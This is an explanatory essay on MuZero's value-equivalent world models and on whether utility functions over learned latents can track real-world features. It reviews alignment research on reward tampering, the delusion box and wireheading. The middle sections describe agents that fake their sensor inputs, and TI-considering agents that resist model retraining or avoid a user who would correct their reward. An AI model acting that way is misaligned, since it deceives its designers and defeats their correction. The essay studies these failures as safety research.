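# Value-Equivalent World Models and Whether Reward-Predictive Latents Refer to Anything Beyond Reward

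## How MuZero learns a model from reward, and the question this raises

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses its moves by planning with a learned model of its environment. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Unlike most earlier models, MuZero's model predicts only rewards and quantities derived from them, not the next image or board position. This raises the question of whether such a model describes anything in the world beyond the reward, which matters to anyone who wants an agent to bring about some state of the world and not just a high score.

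### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may show the whole state (a chessboard) or only part of it (a robot's camera view). The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A designer sets the rule that produces the rewards, hoping that an agent that collects a lot of reward will do the intended task in the process.

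A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a situation under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. An agent can move up or down a column of three squares with an exit at each end. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving by the bottom and 0 for leaving by the top. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is always to move down, the bottom square has value 1, the middle 0.9 and the top 0.81. If γ were 0, only the bottom square would have any value. If γ were 1, all three would have value 1, and an agent in the middle would have no reason to prefer the short way out to a detour.

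The Bellman operator is the standard tool for computing such numbers. It takes any guess V at the values and returns a better one, by adding the immediate reward to the discounted guess for the next situation:

$$(\mathcal{B}^{\pi}V)(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a the action that policy π selects, R the reward and s′ the next state. If the initial guess is zero for all three squares, one update gives 0, 0, 1 from top to bottom, a second gives 0, 0.9, 1, and a third gives the true values 0.81, 0.9, 1, which further updates don't change. The only facts about the environment that each update uses are the immediate reward and the next state.

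A world model can supply those facts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions and observations together. Here it means something narrower, a learned function that predicts what follows from a situation and an action and is used for planning. Such models usually turn observations into a latent state, or latent, which is a vector of numbers that represents the situation, and predict from that rather than from raw images.

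Many designs also train a decoder to rebuild the original observation from the latent, but MuZero does not. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), this reconstruction is optional, but it keeps latents tied to sensory input and makes them less likely to drift towards features that serve only one task.

### Three functions and one loss

MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero planned with a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero replaces the simulator with three neural networks that train together.

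The representation function h turns past observations into a first latent. For Atari video games it takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, about 1.2 million numbers, and returns a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in all. The dynamics function g takes a latent and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent. The prediction function f takes a latent and returns a policy and a value. Writing z for latents,

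$$z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r^{k},z^{k})=g(z^{k-1},a^{k}),\qquad (p^{k},v^{k})=f(z^{k})$$

Training uses stored records of the agent's play. The program picks a moment in a record, encodes the observations up to that moment with h, and then applies g repeatedly, feeding in the actions the agent took next. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this unrolling the model, and they unrolled it for K = 5 steps. The model receives no new observations during these steps, so the fifth latent depends only on the initial encoding and the five actions.

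At every step the program compares three predictions with three targets from the record. The reward target is simply the reward that the agent observed. The value target G is, for Atari, the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the agent's own estimate of what comes after them. In board games it is the final result, scored −1, 0 or +1. The policy target π is the set of move probabilities that the agent's search arrived at when it faced the real position. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up the errors:

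$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r^{k})+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},v^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^{k})\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

The last term only discourages large network weights θ.

No term in this sum compares a latent with anything, so training never checks z⁵ against the real observation five steps later or against the latent that h would have computed from that observation. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a mathematical study of the same scheme in simpler systems, describes MuZero's learning of latent dynamics as implicit: g improves only because better latents lead to better predictions of reward, value and action. The policy target also derives from reward, because the search computes it from predicted rewards and values. In Go, chess and shogi, nothing earns a reward before the end of the game, so the reward term drops out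 and the whole training signal consists of who won and which moves the search favored.

### Planning inside the model

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search over latents, with the latent for the current situation at the root. Each simulation walks down from the root, choosing the action at each node with the best combination of average value so far, prior probability from f, and a bonus for few visits. At the edge of the tree, it calls g once to create a new latent and f once to evaluate it. It then goes back up the path, updating each average with the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted value at the end. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, the visit counts for the actions at the root give the policy from which the agent picks its move.

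AlphaZero's simulator removed illegal moves throughout the search tree and stopped at the end of a game. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it has access to the real environment, and its search can continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this does little harm, because the network soon learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training data.

In 2019 MuZero set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, by both mean and median score. In Go, chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play without being given the rules.

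The design is still in use. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps the unrolled reward, value and policy losses but divides the latent into slots for separate objects and adds a loss for predicting the next latent state.

In a traditional model, the internal state stands for a state of the environment. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero's has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and that its sole purpose is to predict policies, values and rewards accurately. It need not hold enough information to reconstruct the observation or match the true state of the environment, and no other constraint on its meaning applies. The network is "free to represent state" in any form that helps it predict values and policies, and the agent can in effect invent its own internal rules, if those rules lead to the most accurate planning.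 A year later, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explained the same idea to a general audience in *MuZero*, writing that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

### Diamonds and the diamond counter

This freedom is an advantage for winning games, but it becomes awkward when the reward can differ from what the designer cares about.

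Reward tampering means raising the observed reward by influencing the process that produces it, without doing the intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms. An agent may alter the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes it, or it may corrupt the information that program receives. The paper distinguishes both from ordinary gaming, where the reward process works as built but the designer has given a high score to something unwanted.

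The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around and earns reward for each diamond in a goal area. In one version, the reward program receives only the agent's view of four nearby tiles and counts the diamonds that appear there. The grid also has a special tile that adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it. Like a picture taped to a camera lens, the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

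A designer who wants diamonds, rather than a high reading on the diamond counter, might try to define the agent's utility function over the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, ignoring the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, in which reward is computed from the agent's internal estimate of the world's state (a belief-based reward). They give the internal state of a recurrent neural network as an example of such an estimate, citing the MuZero paper. But their argument that the method works in the diamond grid assumes a model trained to predict future observations, and that training encourages the model to track where the real diamonds are. MuZero's model doesn't predict observations, and its reward target in this grid would be the counter's output, which includes fake diamonds. Can the designer's utility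 function be defined over MuZero's latents?

The grid shows why the answer is not obvious. A real diamond in the goal area and a taped picture of one can look identical at a given moment. But the agent's history differs between the two cases, and h receives part of that history, so a latent could preserve the difference. Here it probably would, because the pictures travel with the agent while the diamonds stay where they are, and this affects future reward. Suppose, however, that someone permanently fixes a picture in front of the goal area, and the counter always responds to it exactly as it would to a diamond. The two situations then have the same future rewards under every policy, so the loss does not favour a latent that distinguishes them.

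### Three meanings of "no semantics"

The 2019 phrase settles less than it appears to, since a latent can lack semantics in three different ways.

World content may be not required by the training. This is a fact about the loss, which anyone can check by reading it, and it is all that Schrittwieser and colleagues assert. (The theory of value equivalence makes precise what the training does require.)

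A trained network may contain no information about the world beyond reward, but that depends on its particular weights and does not follow from the loss. In Go, the latent has 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, enough to encode the entire position, and it is hard to see how a network could predict the winner well without encoding where the stones are. There is some indirect evidence that it does encode this. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training, and its search still matched that of AlphaZero with a perfect simulator. A model that did not represent the position should have performed worse. But nearly every stone in Go affects the result, so Go is a poor guide to cases where features of the world do not affect reward. Testing those cases requires examining a trained network, usually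 with a probe, a separate predictor trained to read a given feature out of the latents. Even a positive finding would hold only for the weights examined, because further training can overwrite content that the loss does not require.

The content may also be present but not usable by a designer, who needs a function that reliably scores diamonds from latents. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes a related point about the Dreamer family of world models, whose latents can support good control without being semantically transparent. Everitt and colleagues describe a more specific problem. One model might encode 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour when attached to the other. MuZero's networks change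 throughout training (in 2019 the agent loaded new weights every 1,000 training steps), so a utility function written on its latents could go out of date while the agent was still learning.

Planning adds another difficulty. A utility function for MuZero would have to score the imagined latents that g produces as well as those that h computes from real observations. The loss does not force h and g to encode the same fact in the same way, so a probe fitted to latents from real observations might misread imagined ones. Some misreadings would be harmless, but a search for high-scoring branches will tend to favour latents in which the probe detects diamonds that are not there. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards work only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately, because otherwise the agent may game it by entering belief states that the function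 misinterprets.

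## What a utility function over a learned model requires of that model

A world-directed utility scores the state of the world, but an agent can only infer that state from its observations. Researchers were working on how to build such a utility well before MuZero, prompted by a 2011 argument that even an excellent world model does not stop an agent from faking its own inputs.

### The delusion box

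Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined an agent with full control over what it observes. They split the environment in two. The inner environment stands for the world, and the delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program d to the box. The box applies d to whatever the inner environment has produced, so the agent receives

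$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

where oᵉ is the original observation. At first d leaves observations as they are. The agent can replace it with any other program, including one that ignores the world and outputs a constant.

Ring and Orseau based their idealised agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Poor modelling of the environment therefore can't explain the agents' behaviour, and they differ only in what they maximise.

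For a reinforcement learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Per step, using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will switch, at the latest, when

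$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward switches once it is two-thirds sure of the box. One that expects 0.9 of the maximum switches only when it is about 91 per cent sure, but exploration can bring this probability, P, as close to 1 as needed.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, programs the box to output the shortest string of observations that meets it. An agent that wants to predict its inputs uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility by ruling out possible environments, has no lasting use for the box, because the output of its own program teaches it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. They conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment, only in "some inner value".

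A rich world model is not enough to keep an agent on task if the agent's utility comes from the reward channel. The reinforcement learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so its world model can stay accurate while its reward is no longer connected to the task. Similarly, even if a latent recorded the position of every diamond, an agent that plans for predicted reward would still tape fake diamonds to its camera.

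### Hibbard's reply

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed computing utility from the model instead. He begins with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their well-being and judges it from a mental model built from observations, not from what he currently sees. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

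The formal version has two steps:

$$q=\arg\max_{q'}P(h\mid q')\,\rho(q'),\qquad u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here h is the history of observations and actions, and ρ is a prior that favours shorter programs. The first step picks the single program q that best explains the history. The second step scores each possible history z of that program's internal states with a utility function u_q and averages the scores, weighted by probability.

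In the second of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a bit s that holds its value for four time steps and then takes a new random value. The agent observes a bit o, which normally equals s. The agent can also turn on a delusion box with a switch b, and while the box is on, o shows whatever bit c the agent chooses. At each step the agent names a bit a, and it gets utility 1 if a equals s at the next step.

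The agent begins with a training phase in which it only learns the model. If it turns the switch on for a step or two, changes o, and turns the switch off again, it finds that o returns to its earlier value. Something must have stored that value meanwhile, so a model that explains the observations needs a variable for s that is separate from o. The utility function is first specified in words, as "the environment variable that is observed", and in the learned model this matches s.

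When the agent compares plans, it finds that with the switch off it knows the next value of s on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average utility of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the switch always on, it guesses every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the switch off. If the utility function had compared a with o, the agent could have turned the switch on, copied its last guess into c, and scored 1 at every step. The two cases differ only in which variable the utility function reads, since the model and the environment are the same in both.

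Hibbard's general explanation is that such an agent must keep observing because it needs accurate estimates to score well. This safeguard is limited, because the agent in the example could leave the switch on for three steps out of four without scoring lower, as long as it looked when s changed. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe.

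The rules of probability provide a firmer safeguard, because an agent cannot expect to raise its estimate that something is true through a plan that only alters its observations. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a diamond behind a door, and considers taping a picture of a diamond over the door. Its model predicts that it will see the picture whether or not the diamond is there, so seeing the picture will leave its estimate at 60 per cent. This holds only if the model correctly represents how the agent's actions affect its observations, which is one reason Hibbard insists that utility must depend on the history of actions as well as observations.

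The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard distinguishes environments that the designer knows completely, such as chess, from those like the physical world, where the designer knows enough to describe some of what the agent will find. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. In a partly known environment, the specification might be a text description, a set of images or a table of numbers, and an algorithm has to match it to a structure in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms exist but doesn't describe them. The specification may match no structure or several, and the match may change as the agent learns.

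The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page on the same proposal, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. He might then shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, even though nothing is wrong with his values.

### The state of the world includes the sensors

In Hibbard's example, s and o are separate variables and the utility function depends on s. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that calling a utility function "state-based" does not ensure this separation, because a full description of the world includes the agent's sensors. (Wireheading means an agent's taking control of its own reward.) They therefore split the state into an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and a function d that turns the true reward into the reward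 the agent observes.

If the utility depends only on š, then d drops out of the calculation and the agent has no reason to tamper with it. But take the function

$$u(\check s,d)=d\big(u'(\check s)\big)$$

where u′ gives 1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. This is also a function of the state, and it is simply the observed reward. Suppose the agent has lost the game and fixed its sensor so that it always reports 1. A utility that depends only on the board gives −1. The function above gives 1, the same as for a real win.

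Likewise, taking a latent as input does not make a function world-directed, because the latent may encode the condition of the sensors as well as the state of the world. A function fitted to the observed reward will use the information about the sensors wherever it improves the fit.

Everitt and Hutter also consider utilities that depend slightly on the sensors. If tampering can change the score of any state by at most ε, it can change the agent's estimate of an action's value by at most ε, so a slight dependence may be tolerable. But the bound must hold for every state the agent might reach, and a low average error on a test set does not guarantee that.

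They were less hopeful about writing such a function by hand. It must take the agent's representation as input, and if that representation is opaque, as in a neural network, a good utility function may be very hard to specify. Their alternative does not require identifying the sensors. The agent makes two predictions of the reward in each state, one of what the sensor will report and one of what a set of candidate utility functions would assign. It may take only actions after which the two predictions agree. If an action would jam the sensor at 1, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 with certainty and the second does not, so the agent may not take it.

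Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with five inner states and four kinds of sensor function. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose the tampered sensor that reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent had only untampered states to choose from. The designer still has to supply a prior over utility functions on states, and this prior has to agree with the reward predictions wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter left open how to construct such a prior robustly.

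### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues later turned Hibbard's proposal into a set of conditions. Their starting point is a model that predicts future observations, and they use the term belief state for a summary b of the past that is good enough for this purpose:

$$P(\text{future observations}\mid \text{history},\pi)=P(\text{future observations}\mid b,\pi)$$

Given b, the rest of the history does not improve the forecast. A probability distribution over hidden states of the world would fit this definition. MuZero's latents, the other example, fit it only loosely, because they don't have to support predictions of observations.

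A belief-based reward function takes the belief state b as its input. The agent predicts the belief states that each policy would lead to, adds up their rewards, and picks the policy with the highest total. Observations are no longer rewarded directly and serve only to keep the agent's beliefs grounded in the world.

For this to produce the intended behaviour, the history first has to reveal whether the task is getting done, because a belief state can't contain more information than the observations and actions it summarises. The diamond grid meets this condition. The agent starts with a clear view, and if it tries to add a fifth fake picture, all the fakes disappear, so it can always recover a true view of the diamonds. Where the history is less informative, the reward function can help by giving reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is complete, so that the agent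 has a reason to go and check.

A reward function could also be defined on the history, since the history contains everything that the belief state does. Everitt and colleagues show that this can work in principle with a grid example, in which a designer could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly. A reward function is more useful if it recognises a finished task however the agent got there, and a belief state may make that easier because it condenses a long history into the information the agent plans with.

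The training objective must also favor latents that represent progress on the task. An objective of predicting observations does this only if some possible future observation depends on that progress. Other training targets must likewise depend on it. The main point of dispute about MuZero is whether reward, value and policy targets can meet this condition.

The reward function must then decode the latent correctly, or the agent may seek out latents that the function decodes incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model will leave the relationship between world states and belief states stable. This makes the beliefs interpretable "at least in principle", but it falls far short of providing an interpretation.

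Finally, the model has to keep encoding beliefs in the same way. Suppose that further training turns the first of the two earlier models, which encodes a belief as (0.9, 0.1), into the second, which encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function returns the first number, the agent can now earn 0.9 by becoming confident that the diamond is somewhere else. This is possible even though nothing in the world has changed and the agent's predictions may be as good as before, or better.

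### Two ways to handle a changing model

An agent whose reward function takes its latents as input may therefore pursue different goals before and after a model update. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for handling such a change in goals, which give the agent very different incentives.

In one design, called TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency), the agent takes the coming change into account when it plans. It foresees that a retrained model will lead its future self to pursue something else, which is bad by its present standard. So it may have an incentive to preserve its current model, or to make sure the reward function changes along with the model. The first option is unwelcome to designers because it gives the agent a motive to resist further training, even training that would improve its predictions.

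In the other design (TI-ignoring), the agent plans as if its current model would choose all its future actions. Changes to the model therefore don't affect the score of any plan it considers, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause them. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model, for example, the agent might have other reasons to change it.

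The two kinds of agent behave differently in a related grid where the reward function changes. At first it mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user standing in the grid will correct it if the agent walks past. An agent of the first kind avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent of the second kind neither avoids the user nor interferes with the reward settings, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

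The second design seems safer for a reward function on latents, because the agent won't resist an update that swaps the two numbers. But the agent won't correct the reward function afterwards either, so the designer has to check the reading after each round of training and refit it if necessary.

### Which variable is the diamond?

All of this assumes that the designer can say which part of the model to read. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that this is difficult even to define. Wentworth treats a person's values as a function of the latent variables in that person's own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A latent variable here is any unobserved quantity that a model infers, not necessarily a vector in a neural network. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. But a person can also want ghosts to be happy. If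 there are no ghosts, that variable has no counterpart outside the person's model, and it is unclear what an AI system should do to satisfy the wish.

The problem is to determine what a given variable corresponds to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some cases must have an answer. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and learning about one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. Other concepts may have no counterpart. An AI system that adopts the human's model inherits its mistakes, but one that uses a better model may have no variable for what the human cares about.

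Asking people to score outcomes doesn't avoid this. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds a genocide is taking place, but the person notices only when a picture shows it, perhaps in a news report. The system may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, because the ranking reflects the person's estimate of each world rather than what is happening in it.

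The difficulty is milder for diamonds, because diamonds exist and both models could contain them. But even if some function of the agent's latents matches the designer's concept of a diamond, the designer still has to identify it among all the functions that gave the same answers on the test cases, including one that detects pictures of diamonds.

A long exchange in the comments under *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), a post about aligning AI systems by testing them in simulations, takes up this question for an agent like MuZero. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an agent with a clear utility function module. The post's author answered with a recipe for an agent that maximises diamond tools in the video game Minecraft:

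- Train the world model until it matches the game.
- Find the representation of diamond tools in it and write a simple function that counts them.
- Put this function in place of the game score and train the full agent.

The argument depends on keeping the agent's learned world model, planner and hand-written utility function separate. If the model reproduces the game, then it contains a crisp representation of diamond tools, and a utility function that counts them is correct. The planner searches for plans with a high count, so no other goal can enter. In the real world the model and the planner would be imperfect, but according to the argument these errors need not make the agent pursue the wrong goal, since humans also act on imperfect models and still manage to steer the future. If the agent enters a new domain, the designer has to repeat the steps.

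The commenter replied that the interesting cases are those where the steps cannot be repeated. An agent able to transform the real world would learn new domains on its own initiative, and a diamond concept taken from an earlier model might not apply to what it then learned to do. Small differences between the concept and real diamonds would add up under strong optimisation. The commenter also distinguished a training signal from a utility function. Training an agent on a diamond count will affect its goals somehow, but this is not the same as making the count its goal.

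The argument that the model and the utility function are separate parts is the stronger one for a planner that scores every outcome with the hand-written function. MuZero only partly fits that description, because its search stops after some number of steps and relies on a learned value for everything beyond. A new utility function would therefore need new value estimates, which come from training.

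The commenter is right to worry about imperfect models. Suppose a counter makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one diamond, and the planner compares plans that would produce no diamonds. The highest count will average about 1.5 diamonds among 10 plans and about 3.2 among 1,000. The errors are unbiased, but choosing the plan with the highest count favors overestimates. How much this matters depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

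Both sides assumed the recipe's starting point, a world model that matches the game. This is the most doubtful step for MuZero, because its loss does not require such a model. If diamond tools do not affect the score during the first round of training, the model may contain nothing for the counter to detect. The last step brings back the problem of the changing code, because training the full agent would also change the latents that the counter reads. The author acknowledged something like this in saying that the algorithm would have to locate the concept continuously.

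### The conditions

A utility function over a model's latents is world-directed, and stays so, if:

1. The agent's history of observations and actions reveals the feature that the designer cares about.
2. Training gives the latents a reason to represent that feature.
3. The designer can locate the feature in the latents, and the utility function reads it correctly, in predicted latents as well as those computed from observations.
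4. The score depends on the feature itself and not on the reward signal or the state of the sensors.
5. Further training leaves the code unchanged, or the designer updates the utility function to match.

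## What value equivalence fixes in a model and what it leaves free

Whether training pushes a latent to represent a feature of the world depends on which models satisfy the training objective. If only an accurate model of the environment does, the model must represent the feature somewhere, but if very different models do equally well, some of them may leave it out. For objectives based on value, a series of theorems since 2020 establishes fairly exactly which models qualify, and people who disagree about what MuZero's latents mean can all accept these theorems.

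### Models with the same Bellman updates

Every model has limited capacity, and one that learns to predict the whole next state uses much of it on details that don't affect what the agent should do. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed judging a model only by its results in planning. Value-based planning uses a model to compute Bellman updates, so if two models always produce the same updates, a planner can use either.

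Formally, a model consists of a reward function and a table of transition probabilities. Together they determine a Bellman operator for each policy, written with a tilde to distinguish it from the operator of the real environment. Choose a set Π of policies and a set 𝒱 of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The model is value equivalent to the environment for these sets if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{B}}^{\pi}v=\mathcal{B}^{\pi}v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

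Despite the name, 𝒱 can include functions that are not values, such as one that assigns 1 to every state with a diamond in the goal area and 0 to every other state. If the model's reward function is correct and Π has enough policies to try every action in every state, then a model that matches the updates for this function must give the right probability that a diamond will be in the goal area one step after each action.

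Value equivalence requires a model to satisfy a set of linear equations, all of which the true model satisfies. Adding a policy or a function adds equations, so the set of admissible models can only shrink or stay the same. A model that matches the environment on two functions also matches it on every weighted sum of the two, so a new function rules out more models only if it isn't a weighted sum of the existing functions. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, or none if the agent's networks can't represent it.

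### Counting the free numbers

A small example shows how fast the set shrinks. Suppose an environment has three states and two actions, every transition has a positive probability, and the rewards are known. Each of the six state-action pairs has three transition probabilities that sum to 1, so two are free, and the model has 12 free numbers in total.

Let Π contain the two policies that always take the same action, and let v assign 0, 1 and 2 to the three states. Suppose that for one pair the true probabilities of the next states are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected next value of v is then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A model with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also gives 1.1, as does any model of the form

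$$(0.2+t,\;\;0.5-2t,\;\;0.3+t)$$

with t between −0.2 and 0.25. One free number, t, remains for each of the six pairs, so matching v has cut the total from 12 to 6.

Now we add a function u that assigns 1 to the first state and 0 to the others. Its expected next value is 0.2 in the environment and 0.2 + t in the model, so t must be 0. The same reasoning fixes the remaining free number in each of the other five pairs. A function that assigned 1, 3 and 5 to the states would have added no constraint, because it equals 2v + 1.

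Positive probabilities matter here because they let us adjust the model in both directions. If an action always led to the state where v is 0, matching the expected value of v alone would determine the model's transition probabilities for that action.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound. If Π contains m suitably different policies and 𝒱 contains k linearly independent functions, the number of free dimensions is at most

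$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\right)$$

where |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions. With three states, two actions and two policies, this gives 12, 6 and 0 for one, two and three functions. It agrees with the count by hand if the first function is a constant, which adds no information because the probabilities sum to 1 anyway. Policies matter too. If Π contained only the policy that always takes the first action, the six numbers for the second action would stay free however many functions 𝒱 contained.

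Fixing every transition in an environment with a million states would require 999,999 non-constant functions, so training on a few value-like quantities leaves the transitions far from fully determined. Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In two small grid problems and a pole-balancing task, they limited model capacity and compared value-equivalent training with ordinary training on next states. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, most clearly when capacity was tight.

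### Proper value equivalence

A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value:

$$\tilde v_{\pi}=v_{\pi}\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

The condition now amounts to testing each policy's Bellman operator only on that policy's own value function, so individual Bellman updates may be wrong for most functions. The test includes a function that detects diamonds only if it happens to be some policy's value function.

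This is why the set of admissible models need not shrink to one, even with every policy included. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and a single action that always moves from one to the other. Leaving A earns 1, leaving B earns nothing, and γ is 0.5. The value of A is 4/3 and the value of B is 2/3. Now take a model in which nothing ever moves. A leads back to A with a reward of 2/3 each time, and B leads back to B with a reward of 1/3. The discounted sum for A is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 and so on, which comes to 4/3, and the sum for B is 2/3. With one action there is only one policy, so this model gives every policy its true value although all its transitions are wrong. (MuZero's training would reject it, because MuZero also compares rewards step by step, and 2/3 is not 1.)

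Grimm and colleagues use a construction of this kind in their proofs, but they also found such models by training. They trained 120 models from random starting points on Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the square in the upper right. Models that had to match single Bellman updates ended up much closer together than models that had to match only values. Paths through one of the values-only models included many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, but the model's values are still right because the errors balance out.

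Planning with such a model still finds a policy that is optimal in the environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some other policy has a higher value in the environment in at least one state. The model gives both policies their true values, so the other policy also has a higher value in the model, which contradicts the assumption. The model only needs to give the correct values for deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state, because every environment of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy and the model might give it too low a value.

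### A room whose colour never affects reward

The most important result for a designer concerns features that make no difference to value. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and under every policy in Π the value depends on x alone. Then Grimm and colleagues show that a model can give y arbitrary dynamics and still be properly value equivalent. To evaluate an action, a Bellman update averages the next value over all possible next states:

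$$\sum_{x',y'}p(x',y'\mid x,y,a)\,v_{\pi}(x')=\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,y,a)\,v_{\pi}(x')$$

y′ no longer appears on the right-hand side. So for any fixed setting of y, a model can predict rewards and x correctly while moving y to that setting after every step, regardless of how y really changes.

For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for walking out of a room. The walls are red or blue, and the agent can repaint them, but their colour affects neither the reward nor the agent's movements. In one admissible model, the walls turn blue after every action, and in another they keep their present colour forever, even when the agent paints them. Both models give the right value for any policy that ignores the colour, such as walking straight to the door.

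Suppose the designer wants red walls and writes a utility function that reads the colour from the latents perfectly. With either model, the planner will never choose to paint a blue wall red, because painting doesn't change the predicted colour. The utility function is correct, but the model is wrong about what the agent's actions do.

The picture permanently fixed in front of the diamond grid's goal area is the same kind of case. Here y records whether the object there is a diamond or a picture. A model that turns diamonds into pictures at every step satisfies proper value equivalence.

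The theorem requires that the policies in Π not make value depend on y. Suppose the agent stands two steps from the door, the walls are red, and γ is 0.9. The policy "walk while the walls are red, stop while they are blue" has a true value of 0.9. In the model where walls turn blue after every action, the agent stops after one step and the value is 0, so including this policy in Π would exclude the model. Value equivalence leaves free the features that neither the reward nor the policies in Π respond to. An agent that learns only to leave the room has no lasting reason to follow a policy that responds to colour, so its own behaviour is unlikely to exclude the model.

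### What more reward functions would fix

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, approached the problem from the other end and asked which transitions are consistent with an agent's values. They assume that the states, the rewards and the policy are known, and they use Q-values, which give the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. If the environment is deterministic, and the reward depends on the state s′ that the action leads to, then

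$$Q(s,a)=r(s')+\gamma V(s')$$

The right-hand side can be computed for every possible s′, and the next state is the one for which it equals the left-hand side. This works as long as no two states give the same number, which is true for almost every reward function. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the values for one such reward function are therefore enough to recover every transition.

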